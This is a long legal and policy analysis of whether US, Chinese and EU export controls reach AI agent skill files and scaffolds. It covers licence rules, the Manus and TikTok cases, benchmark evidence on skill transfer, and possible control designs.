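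Agents make this harder to apply. Suppose the Ohio company's sales agent reads a customer's email mentioning work for the Intelligence Bureau, stores the fact in its memory and sends the library anyway, without any employee having read the email. BIS hasn't said whether an agent's notes count as the company's knowledge, but the company would have a weak argument that it didn't know if it had set up the agent to handle exports and never reviewed what the agent recorded.

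### Help from US persons

The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires U.S. persons to have a licence to "support" certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, or military intelligence in the countries covered by section 744.22, even if they export nothing. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" these activities. It also includes moving items outside the EAR from one foreign country to another for these purposes.

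US persons are citizens, permanent residents, certain refugees, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. The Brazilian engineer in California therefore counts as a US person when she helps someone else build an agent, even though she is a foreign person when she reads the company's bellows skill.

Publishing a scaffold doesn't remove this restriction on services. An American who installs an open-source scaffold for the Intelligence Bureau needs a licence for the work, even though the scaffold is outside the EAR. Posting the scaffold publicly is much harder to describe as a service to the Bureau.

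BIS added military intelligence to these rules in a Federal Register notice of January 2021. In July 2024 it proposed adding other military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies, but the regulation didn't include them as of August 2026. BIS can also notify US persons that a particular activity needs a licence because it could involve support for one of the existing uses. It has done this for some work on advanced chipmaking in China, and could try something similar for work on agents.

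### Training models and renting chips

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued guidance on AI training. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that a licence may be necessary in three situations that involve training models for parties headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China:

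- Someone exports advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for the training.
- A company that already has such chips transfers them to that use.
- A US person provides support or services that may assist the training.

All three depend on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Summaries that leave out this condition make the guidance sound like a ban on helping any Chinese company train a model.

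An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, argues that the BIS guidance gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. That goes too far if it applies to every Chinese model. BIS said that access to chips for training could enable military uses, but an exporter can't learn from such a general warning what one customer will do. The guidance does make specific warning signs harder to ignore. BIS also said it could put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that could support military uses, even if they hadn't violated the EAR.

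BIS describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate its output and improve its performance. Fine-tuning fits this description, but writing a skill by hand doesn't. The distinction matters little for a US person who knows the finished agent is for military intelligence, because section 744.6 covers any service that may assist military intelligence.

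The rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 goes further on computing power. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country remote access to a "significant" amount of computing. The requirement applies even without a link to the military. BIS aims to limit both the training and the running of advanced models. It reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

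According to Morrison Foerster, access is significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre in Norway that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese agent developer is under the threshold. If it is linked to a site in Sweden that rents the same developer another 300, their combined total processing performance is about 12.7 million and the control applies. Sites are linked if they share resources and work as a single whole. The control also applies if a data centre starts such a service after receiving the chips. Operators already above the threshold had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

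Section 744.24 covers the chips, servers and certain related software and technology, but not the agent developer's skills or scaffold. An American company could send that developer an EAR99 skill library without a licence under this section, although the developer might have fewer chips to run the agents that use it.

### Defense services and sanctions

Section 744.6 does not apply where the State Department or the Treasury already restricts the same activity. Under the ITAR, a US person who helps a foreign person design, make, test, repair or operate a defense article provides a "defense service" and needs the State Department's approval, even if the helper uses only public information. Tuning a foreign manufacturer's agent to design better tank transmissions would therefore be a defense service, although improving the manufacturer's payroll agent probably wouldn't be. The State Department's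 policy is to deny such approvals for China.

Treasury sanctions also cover services. Americans generally may not deal with anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, or provide services to Iran, without authorisation.

Congress has limited the president's power to use sanctions against "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Legion LegalTech relied on this exemption in its lawsuit over the Anthropic order. The Treasury interprets it as covering existing works but not those made or substantially altered for the customer. Its Iran rules also exclude software subject to the EAR. A finished skill that anyone can buy as text has a reasonable claim to the exemption, much like a manual, but a skill written to order for a blocked bank or a private Python scaffold sent to Iran does not.

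### One library, two firms and an engineer

Suppose the Ohio company removes the bellows skill from its library, leaving only EAR99 files and a few that are outside the EAR. Two Chinese manufacturers ask for a copy. Neither is under sanctions, but the first is on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR. The company needs a licence to send the first manufacturer the leak-test skill, the scaffold or any other EAR99 file, but not to send it the house style guide.

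The second manufacturer isn't on the list and makes valves for breweries, so the company can send it the whole library without a licence. The company would need a licence if it learned that the manufacturer planned to pass the files to the listed firm or use them for military intelligence.

Suppose an engineer in Ohio offers to tune each firm's agent without sending any files. The Entity List restricts items, not services as such, so she could change the listed firm's settings or explain published methods without a licence. But if she writes that firm a new system prompt explaining how to run a test bench, she has probably exported unpublished technology, and she needs a licence just as she would for a skill file. The same prompt written for the unlisted valve maker would be EAR99 and normally need no licence.

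The recipient's military work can change these answers. The table assumes that the library contains nothing about weapons and that the engineer supplies no unpublished technology:

| Recipient in China | Sending the private EAR99 library | Tuning the recipient's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted valve maker | No licence | No licence |
| Manufacturer on the Entity List for all items | BIS licence | No licence |
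| Unlisted tank maker | No BIS licence | State Department approval if the agent works on tanks |
| Unlisted contractor known to be building the agent for the Intelligence Bureau | BIS licence under 744.22 | BIS licence under 744.6 |

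## Technology export rules in China and Europe

An American exporter decides whether a skill or a scaffold is software or technology, and then looks for a list entry that describes it. China organises its main list of controlled know-how by field, and the form of a file hardly matters. The European Union (EU) shares most of its definitions with the United States but attaches different duties to them.

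### China's technology catalogue

China's commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The prohibited technologies listed in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, include the technique for making Xuan paper, which calligraphers use, and the key acupuncture points for anaesthesia in cranial surgery. The restricted list is much longer and covers many fields, including drones, encryption and software.

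China's regulation on technology trade applies to transfers abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including transfers of trade secrets and technical services. Emailing a scaffold to a foreign buyer, or teaching the buyer's engineers to build one, can therefore be an export. An exporter of restricted technology needs official approval before negotiating seriously with a buyer, and then a licence after they sign a contract.

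The catalogue often lists code and know-how in the same item. For example, its item on recognising printed Chinese characters includes "program structure, main algorithms, and source code". Under the EAR, an exporter would have to divide these between software and technology entries.

The entries closest to AI agents date from 28 August 2020, when the commerce ministry restricted "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology" and technology for recommending content to users based on data analysis. Read literally, the first could have covered almost any chatbot. A revision in December 2023 cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the revision also narrowed the interface entry, which now covers only interfaces specialised for Chinese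 and the languages of China's ethnic minorities.

The recommendation entry kept its scope but gained examples, such as learning a user's preferences and matching them with content, "based on continuous training and optimization with massive data". The entry probably doesn't cover an agent that only writes in its memory that a customer prefers short reports, though it much more closely fits an agent that a company keeps training on millions of users' choices.

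Another entry restricts "vulnerability discovery and mining technology" and technology for writing and injecting malicious code. It has no threshold and mentions no file type. A private skill that explains in plain Chinese how to find flaws in industrial controllers could be covered, even if the scaffold that loads it is ordinary.

### TikTok's algorithm

The 2020 entries appeared three weeks after President Donald Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Trump was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The catalogue named no company, but analysts quickly concluded that the entry on recommendation technology covered TikTok, according to CEP Magazine (2020). ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval to sell the algorithm with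 the app.

China relied on this position for more than five years. In March 2023 its commerce ministry said selling TikTok would export technology and need approval under Chinese law. When China and the United States agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said it included a licence to use the algorithm and that they would review the technology export. The deal closed in January 2026. A joint venture now runs the American app and retrains the algorithm on American users' data.

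The entry meant that the buyers needed Beijing's consent to get this particular code and the experience that had gone into it. It did not keep the capability inside China, because American companies already had good recommendation algorithms and nothing in the catalogue could stop them from building better ones.

### The sale of Manus

Manus is a general-purpose agent that browses the web, writes reports and analyses data. When it launched in March 2025, it ran on models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Much of what its developer, Butterfly Effect, had built was therefore the scaffold around those models.

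Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, it closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought the company in late December for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment.

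In April a different body, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the sale undone, China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports. The commission is China's state planner and houses the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The stated ground was national security, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The authorities apparently did not say publicly whether their concern was the agent's code, its engineers' know-how or its data.

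China blocked an investment in the Manus case, so accounts that call it an export control decision are imprecise. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that investigators were separately looking at whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. No finding against Manus has become public.

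The catalogue may have been poorly suited to this case. A general agent that works in many languages doesn't obviously have an interface "specialised" for Chinese, and planning a research task isn't content recommendation. Under investment review, the commission did not have to show that any file in the scaffold matched a catalogue entry.

Meta had said that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told certain users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase. The deletion date was 24 August, according to *'Independent company':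 Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026).

An order like this can reverse a change of ownership and cut off access to a codebase, but it can't remove what Meta's engineers learned about the agent while the two companies worked together. Because part of the product's value lies in know-how, blocking the sale in advance would have protected much more than undoing it did.

### Open weights and the October 2026 draft

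The Reuters report in The Straits Times also described meetings between Chinese officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open. Two of the report's sources said any restrictions might apply only to future models. Two weeks later, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

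Commentators disagreed about what this meant for open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the steady release of capable open models to end soon, because people can easily remove their safeguards and Beijing would not tolerate the results for long. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought the government had not yet decided. He noted that officials could have stopped earlier releases but chose not to, and that open models had won Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad. He doubted that fear of domestic dissidents would change the government's approach, but thought the threat of cyberattacks might.

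On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government published a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. According to the official announcement, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), the draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

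The draft would prohibit exports of agents that reach a high level of performance and specifically or mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). It would also prohibit exports of large models trained on China's "core data". Exports of lesser models would be restricted, and a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described this as a split between "core" and "important" models. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes the leading models as the target.

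Cyberattacks feature prominently in the draft, consistent with Webster's analysis. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. Both controls are defined by function, so they should apply whether the ability comes from the weights, a skill or the scaffold.

China's export controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences that would let companies export almost as soon as they file, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). In the United States, BIS doesn't generally ask anyone to file before publishing. China's filing requirement gives Beijing notice of each new release and a process to which it could later add conditions.

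The ministry also addressed remote use, which the June 2026 order against Anthropic had left unclear in the United States. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export, but letting the customer use it through an API, an app or a website does not, nor does putting a lightweight version on a local device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The ministry was addressing large models, but the same test suggests that a hosted agent is outside the controls if its scaffold and skills stay on a server in China.

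Exporters of the 40 technologies already have to register each export beforehand, and must do so until the final catalogue takes effect. They have to state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. The duty covers licensing and sales of intellectual property, as well as cases where a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a technology in China. A sale like Manus's closely fits the last case, but a general-purpose agent would still have to match one of the listed technologies for the duty to apply.

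### The EU dual-use regulation

Regulation 2021/821 has governed EU exports of dual-use items since September 2021. It applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Its main list, Annex I, comes largely from the same international groups as the American list. The two lists also use the same code format, so the Wassenaar entry on tools for intrusion software is 4D004 on both lists.

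Many definitions also match, including that of a program, so whether a SKILL.md file is a program is as unsettled in the EU as in the US. The EU's definition of technology is narrower, however. It still covers only specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, which is close to the wording BIS replaced in 2016. Its definition of "use" joins the same six activities with "and". If an Italian valve maker had the Ohio company's 40-page guide to its test bench, the guide might not count as technology for using the bench, because it covers operation and maintenance but not overhaul. The valve maker might still have to treat parts of the guide as technology for producing valves, since inspection is a stage of production.

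Notes at the front of Annex I exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which the EU defines much as the EAR defines published material. The EU definition adds that copyright restrictions don't take material out of the public domain. A skill on a public website is therefore in the public domain even if its licence forbids copying, a point that the EAR leaves to interpretation. The notes also exempt basic scientific research, and most software that shops sell to the general public for users to install themselves.

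Sending listed software or technology out of the EU electronically is an export, and so is making it available online to people outside. The EU has no general deemed export rule, so if a Brazilian engineer who lives and works in Milan opens the skill on designing bellows, the company hasn't exported it.

The catch-all clause, Article 4, covers unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts of illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Under the comparable American rules, the exporter's knowledge is often enough to require a licence, without any notice from BIS.

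"Military end use" is also fairly narrow. It means building an item into military goods, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in a plant that makes them. A scaffold that runs inside a military drone would qualify, but one that helps an army's planners write schedules probably wouldn't, because it isn't built into military goods.

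Article 5 also covers unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The tools must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. An agent built to watch dissidents' accounts could qualify, even though no list entry mentions agents.

The rules on technical assistance, in Article 8, come closest to covering know-how itself. They define assistance to include instruction, training and passing on working knowledge or skills, whether in person, by telephone or by email. They also cover help given to foreign residents who are only visiting the EU. But the licence requirement generally applies only when the assistance relates to a listed item that may be intended for one of the purposes in Article 4. Member states may extend the requirement to unlisted items. The regulation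 therefore does not normally control the tuning of a foreign company's ordinary agent, though sanctions may forbid it.

The EU has considered export controls on AI itself. Before the American rule on model weights came out, CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether to impose such controls. In September 2025, the Commission updated Annex I to add quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and certain advanced computing chips, and the update took effect that November. It did not add model weights, prompts or agents, and there is no sign that the EU added them in 2026.

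### The same files under each list

The table applies each list to five private files. It leaves out encryption and the rules on users and uses. The flaw-finding skill is assumed to contain real, unpublished know-how.

| File | US list | China, July 2025 catalogue | China, October 2026 draft | EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose scaffold | Not listed | Not listed, unless its interface is specialised for Chinese | Depends on the agent's performance and use | Not listed |
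| Code that learns users' tastes from massive data | Not listed | Restricted | Restricted | Not listed |
| Skill on finding software flaws | Listed only if it is technology for developing intrusion software | Restricted | Restricted | Same as the US |
| SKILL.md for leak tests | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Weights of a leading closed model | No entry of their own | No entry of their own | Restricted or prohibited, depending on the model | No entry of their own |

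China's draft catalogue lists fields of know-how, so it covers scaffolds and skills more easily than 4E091, the American entry for model weights, did. 4E091 could not cover a scaffold, however much the scaffold added to a model. The Chinese draft can cover an agent because of what it does and whom it serves, regardless of which parts were trained.

This reach makes the rules harder to apply. A developer could estimate whether a model had passed 10²⁶ operations, but whether it "mainly" serves government work is a matter of judgement, and the answer can change when a customer installs new skills. The Chinese ministry says that most of the proposed entries have specific technical indicators, which should make performance easier to assess but not help much with assessing use. The 2020 interface entry had no such limits and was broad enough to cover an ordinary chatbot until the ministries narrowed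 it more than three years later.

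## Whether a control on skills and scaffolds could be written and enforced

A US control on skills or scaffolds would make sense only if these files greatly improve a model's performance and also do so when used with other models. Since late 2025, researchers have measured both effects by keeping the model the same and changing the files around it.

### How much skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without skills from human experts. The skills could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain the answers. With skills, the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

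In a comparison directly relevant to export policy, skills raised the score of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without skills. Both models ran in the same scaffold. Without skills, GLM 5.1 passed 32.7 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 51.5 percent. With skills, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4 percent, but GPT-5.5 was still ahead at 67.3 percent.

Skills added 28.8 points in natural science and 18.9 in cybersecurity, but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models are already well trained. Results got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill's method was too elaborate. Some of the average gain may also come simply from giving the model more text, since the experiment did not test irrelevant text of the same length.

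Skills that a model writes for itself in one attempt have mostly failed to help. In the three combinations Li and colleagues tested, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none, partly because they spent effort writing the skills or never opened them. In *EvoMoSkill*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write one skill for each of five benchmarks and tested the skills on five other models. The skills lowered 11 of the 25 scores and raised nine.

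Models do much better when they can test a skill and revise it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, had one model edit a skill after studying another model's attempts, and kept an edit only if it raised the score on separate tasks. GPT-5.5's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 82.3 percent, with skills of only about 300 to 2,000 tokens. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used the same model, GPT-6 Luna, both to improve the skills and to do the tasks:

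| Skills given to GPT-6 Luna | Pass rate on 83 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model in one attempt | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Revised by the model after testing | 60.7% |

Producing skills this way requires a computer that can score each attempt, so it works better for spreadsheet tasks than for laboratory work. Where such scoring is possible, a foreign team with a good model can produce its own skills without importing any.

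### Whether skills work on other models

Feng and colleagues also moved finished skill libraries, unchanged, between three models on three benchmarks. In all 18 transfers, the receiving model scored higher than it did without skills. On simulated household tasks, a library developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the open-weight model Qwen3-32B's score from 40.3 to 80.6 percent, close to the 86.6 percent Qwen3-32B reached with a library developed for it.

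Other transfers have worked less well. *SkillRevise* (2026) gave other models skills that GPT-5.5 had produced, and tested them on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 14 of these tasks without skills, 27 with GPT-5.5's skills and 38 with skills revised for DeepSeek. For Kimi 2.6, the figures were 16, 19 and 33. The American model's skills gave DeepSeek about half the gain that the revised skills did, and Kimi less than a fifth. The choice of tasks favours GPT-5.5's skills, so the benefit on other tasks may be smaller.

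Skills can also fail when the job changes. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for PDF documents developed in one professional role lowered agents' scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points when they used it in another. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared eleven models and found that skills for a whole task hurt performance on new tasks, while skills for smaller steps could help. Skills written as text transferred better than those written as code. This complicates export control, because text is harder to classify and has the stronger First Amendment claim.

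### How much the scaffold adds

Results for scaffolds vary much more. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 analyses biological data on where molecules sit in tissue. The model scored 38.4 percent in a basic scaffold, 48.1 percent in Claude Code and 61.7 percent in a scaffold called Latch.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found almost no such effect on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the choice among three models 2.7 percent and the choice of scaffold 0.3 percent. The scaffold mainly changed how many tokens the models used. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

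The difference is probably because newer models need less help with ordinary programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on a standard test of software repair. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. An unsuitable scaffold can still greatly lower a good model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent on a small version of the same test after a change of scaffold.

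Good scaffolds for programming are public and fairly interchangeable, so controlling them would achieve little. A private scaffold for a specialised science may be worth much more to a foreign laboratory.

### What Congress has proposed to cover

The *ENFORCE Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 8 May 2024, would have amended ECRA to let BIS control AI systems that could threaten national security. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it also covered US persons' activities related to such systems. Until BIS wrote its own definition, a "covered" system would have been one that performed very well at certain dangerous tasks or "could foreseeably be modified" to do so.

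This definition depends on what a system can do, whereas 4E091 depended on training computation. That system can include a scaffold and skills as well as a model. Adding a skill could be the foreseeable modification that brings a model under the definition. But a skill file alone is not an AI system, so the bill would have reached it mainly through the power over US persons' activities or as part of a larger product.

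S. 5616, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress later that year, would have created an AI safety review office. It treated frontier models, chips and rented computing infrastructure as separate subjects of oversight, which was closer to the approach of 4E091. Neither bill became law. The pending Remote Access Security Act avoids having to define an AI system because it applies to any "item".

### Five possible designs

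BIS could write a list entry based on function, covering software and technology specially designed to make an AI agent do something dangerous, such as breaking into industrial control systems without human help. The entry could cover a private attack skill as well as an attack scaffold. It would not cover published files or general scaffolds that a strong model can use for the same purpose. Companies that test their clients' security would bear most of the burden, as they would have under the first US proposal on intrusion software. Officials would also have to read the instructions to classify them, which raises the First Amendment problem.

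BIS might try to avoid judging content by listing any skill that raised a score on a hacking test by, say, 15 points. But in *SkillsBench*, the same set of skills raised the score of one combination of model and scaffold by 4.1 points and another by 25.7. An exporter would have to know which model the recipient used, and the classification could change when the recipient switched models.

**An entry for technology required to use controlled weights.** BIS would first have to list weights again, and because it reads "use" narrowly, it would have to name "operation" in the entry. The entry could catch private instructions for running a very large controlled model across hundreds of chips, but it would miss most skills. If a skill also works on DeepSeek or Qwen, it is hard to argue that anything in it is peculiarly responsible for the controlled model's performance. The burden would fall on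 a few developers and the cloud companies that host their weights.

**An interim or temporary control** is the fastest option. To use the 0Y521 series, the Commerce Department must decide, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The Bureau of Industry and Security put its 2020 entry for geospatial software into effect the day it was published, then took comments for two months. Section 4817 of ECRA also allows "is-informed" letters to individual companies.

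A temporary control could stop one company from exporting a newly discovered dangerous library. It would not affect copies already abroad or similar files at other companies, unless BIS covered those too. The named company would bear nearly all the burden and might have no time to prepare, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

According to the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the department also may not use section 4817 to control technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, the part of sanctions law that protects informational materials. Legion LegalTech relied on that protection in its lawsuit, but no court has decided whether a private skill in plain English qualifies. The department also doesn't have to require a licence when a company sells a finished item, with its associated technology, that it generally offers to customers, so it could exempt ordinary commercial agents.

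**Conditions attached to a model licence.** If BIS again required licences for closed models, it could make each licence depend on how the developer handled the skills and other files used with the model. A licence could, for example, require the developer to give its skills for offensive security work only to vetted customers. The Commerce Department made a similar bargain when it withdrew the June order after Anthropic agreed to certain security commitments.

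This design could also cover files that customers write themselves, if the model is hosted. When an agent loads a skill, the scaffold sends the text to the model on the developer's servers, where a filter can check it. No list entry gives the government such a direct way to see a private skill in use. However, a valve company's trade secrets would pass through a system that screens for suspicious content. The design would not cover open-weight models, and a customer who objected to the checks could move its skills to one.

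Without a new control, existing rules would still cover the Kansas company's finishing steps, tools described in 4D004, and exports to listed or military intelligence users. They would still not cover a private library that made an unlisted Chinese company's agents much better at ordinary programming. Exporters would face no new licence requirements, but they would have to keep guessing whether BIS considers a SKILL.md file software, technology or neither.

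### The statute's own criteria

Before officials identify an emerging technology under section 4817, they must consider its development in foreign countries, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The statute sets no threshold for these criteria and requires them only for that process, but they are also a reasonable test of the other designs.

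Foreign availability weighs against a broad control on skills. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills in public and partner collections by spring 2026, including some duplicates. Foreign researchers also know how to make them. *EvoMoSkill* comes from a team at Zhejiang University in China, and Microsoft developed *SkillOpt* with three universities in Shanghai. Both teams have published their code.

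The answer may be different for a skill that records years of failed experiments on physical equipment, because a foreign agent can't reproduce those lessons by running a scoring program overnight. This supports controls on particular subjects, and the existing rules on "required" technology already impose such controls for listed items.

The effect on American development would also depend on how broad the control was. Companies revise skills often, so waiting for licences under a general control would slow updates to foreign offices. A company might also need a licence before a foreign engineer in California could open a colleague's debugging notes. A narrow entry for attack skills would affect far fewer people, though they would include defenders who need to share such material quickly.

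### Copying and leaks

Effectiveness is the hardest criterion to meet, because skills are so small. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes:

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes

A 20-kilobyte skill is 2 × 10⁴ bytes, or a hundred million times smaller. The median skill in Li and colleagues' sample was smaller still, at 7.2 kilobytes including scripts and other files.

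The data-rate limits in the January 2025 rule relied on weights being this large. A limit of 63 kilobytes per second, which holds back a one-terabyte file for six months, gives almost no protection to skills or agent code:

| File | Size | Time to copy at 63 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with 10¹² parameters | 2 terabytes | About a year |
| File that exposed Claude Code's source | 59.8 megabytes | About 16 minutes |
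| Library of 200 large skills | 4 megabytes | About a minute |
| One large skill | 20 kilobytes | A third of a second |

The accidental release of Claude Code's source code shows how quickly agent code can spread. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had accidentally released "some internal source code" for the product (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*). TechSpot (2026) reported that version 2.1.88 of the public package included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. An intern at a blockchain start-up posted a download link by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, according to VentureBeat (2026), and copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours.

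Anthropic withdrew the package and, as Trend Micro (2026) reports, sent copyright takedown notices. By then developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*. The personal website pete-builds (2026) reported that some were rewriting it in other programming languages to avoid the notices. An export licence requirement would not have prevented any of this, because Anthropic never meant to send the code to anyone.

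However, the leak is a poor guide to what happens to most private files. Anthropic had put the file in a famous product's public package, which developers around the world were downloading. A valve company's skill library has a smaller audience and no public download page. The leak also didn't include Claude's weights, so foreign users of the copied scaffold still needed access to a model.

### Whether compliance can do the work

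These facts make it easy to argue that controls are futile. An employee can paste a skill into a private message that no customs officer will see. The recipient can reword it so that a search for the original finds nothing. A foreign company that can't get the file may be able to have its own agents write a similar one.

Most controlled know-how has always been easy to carry. The instructions for finishing a military hinge, for example, fit in a paragraph that an engineer can memorise. Export controls on technology rely mainly on companies that classify their files, restrict access, train staff and refuse certain customers. These companies have contracts and reputations to lose, and the government can punish them years later using their emails and access logs as evidence. A determined thief can still steal the know-how, but the controls are much better at preventing a US company from openly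 selling it, teaching the buyer's engineers and sending improvements every month.

The transfer experiments give this reply some support. DeepSeek completed 13 more tasks with GPT-5.5's skills unchanged, and another 11 when the skills were revised for it. A buyer that steals a skill library once gets the first gain, but may need experienced people or many tests to get the second. If the control bars the American company from helping with the revision, it still has some value after the files leak. It has less value if a model can revise the skills itself, as GPT-6 Luna did.

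Compliance also depends on whether companies can tell which files a rule covers. Defence contractors can do this because they know which parts they make for military aircraft. A control on every skill that makes an agent more capable would require the same of millions of authors, many of whom have never heard of the EAR. A narrower control on skills for attacking industrial systems would mostly affect security companies, many of which already have to check their tools against 4D004.
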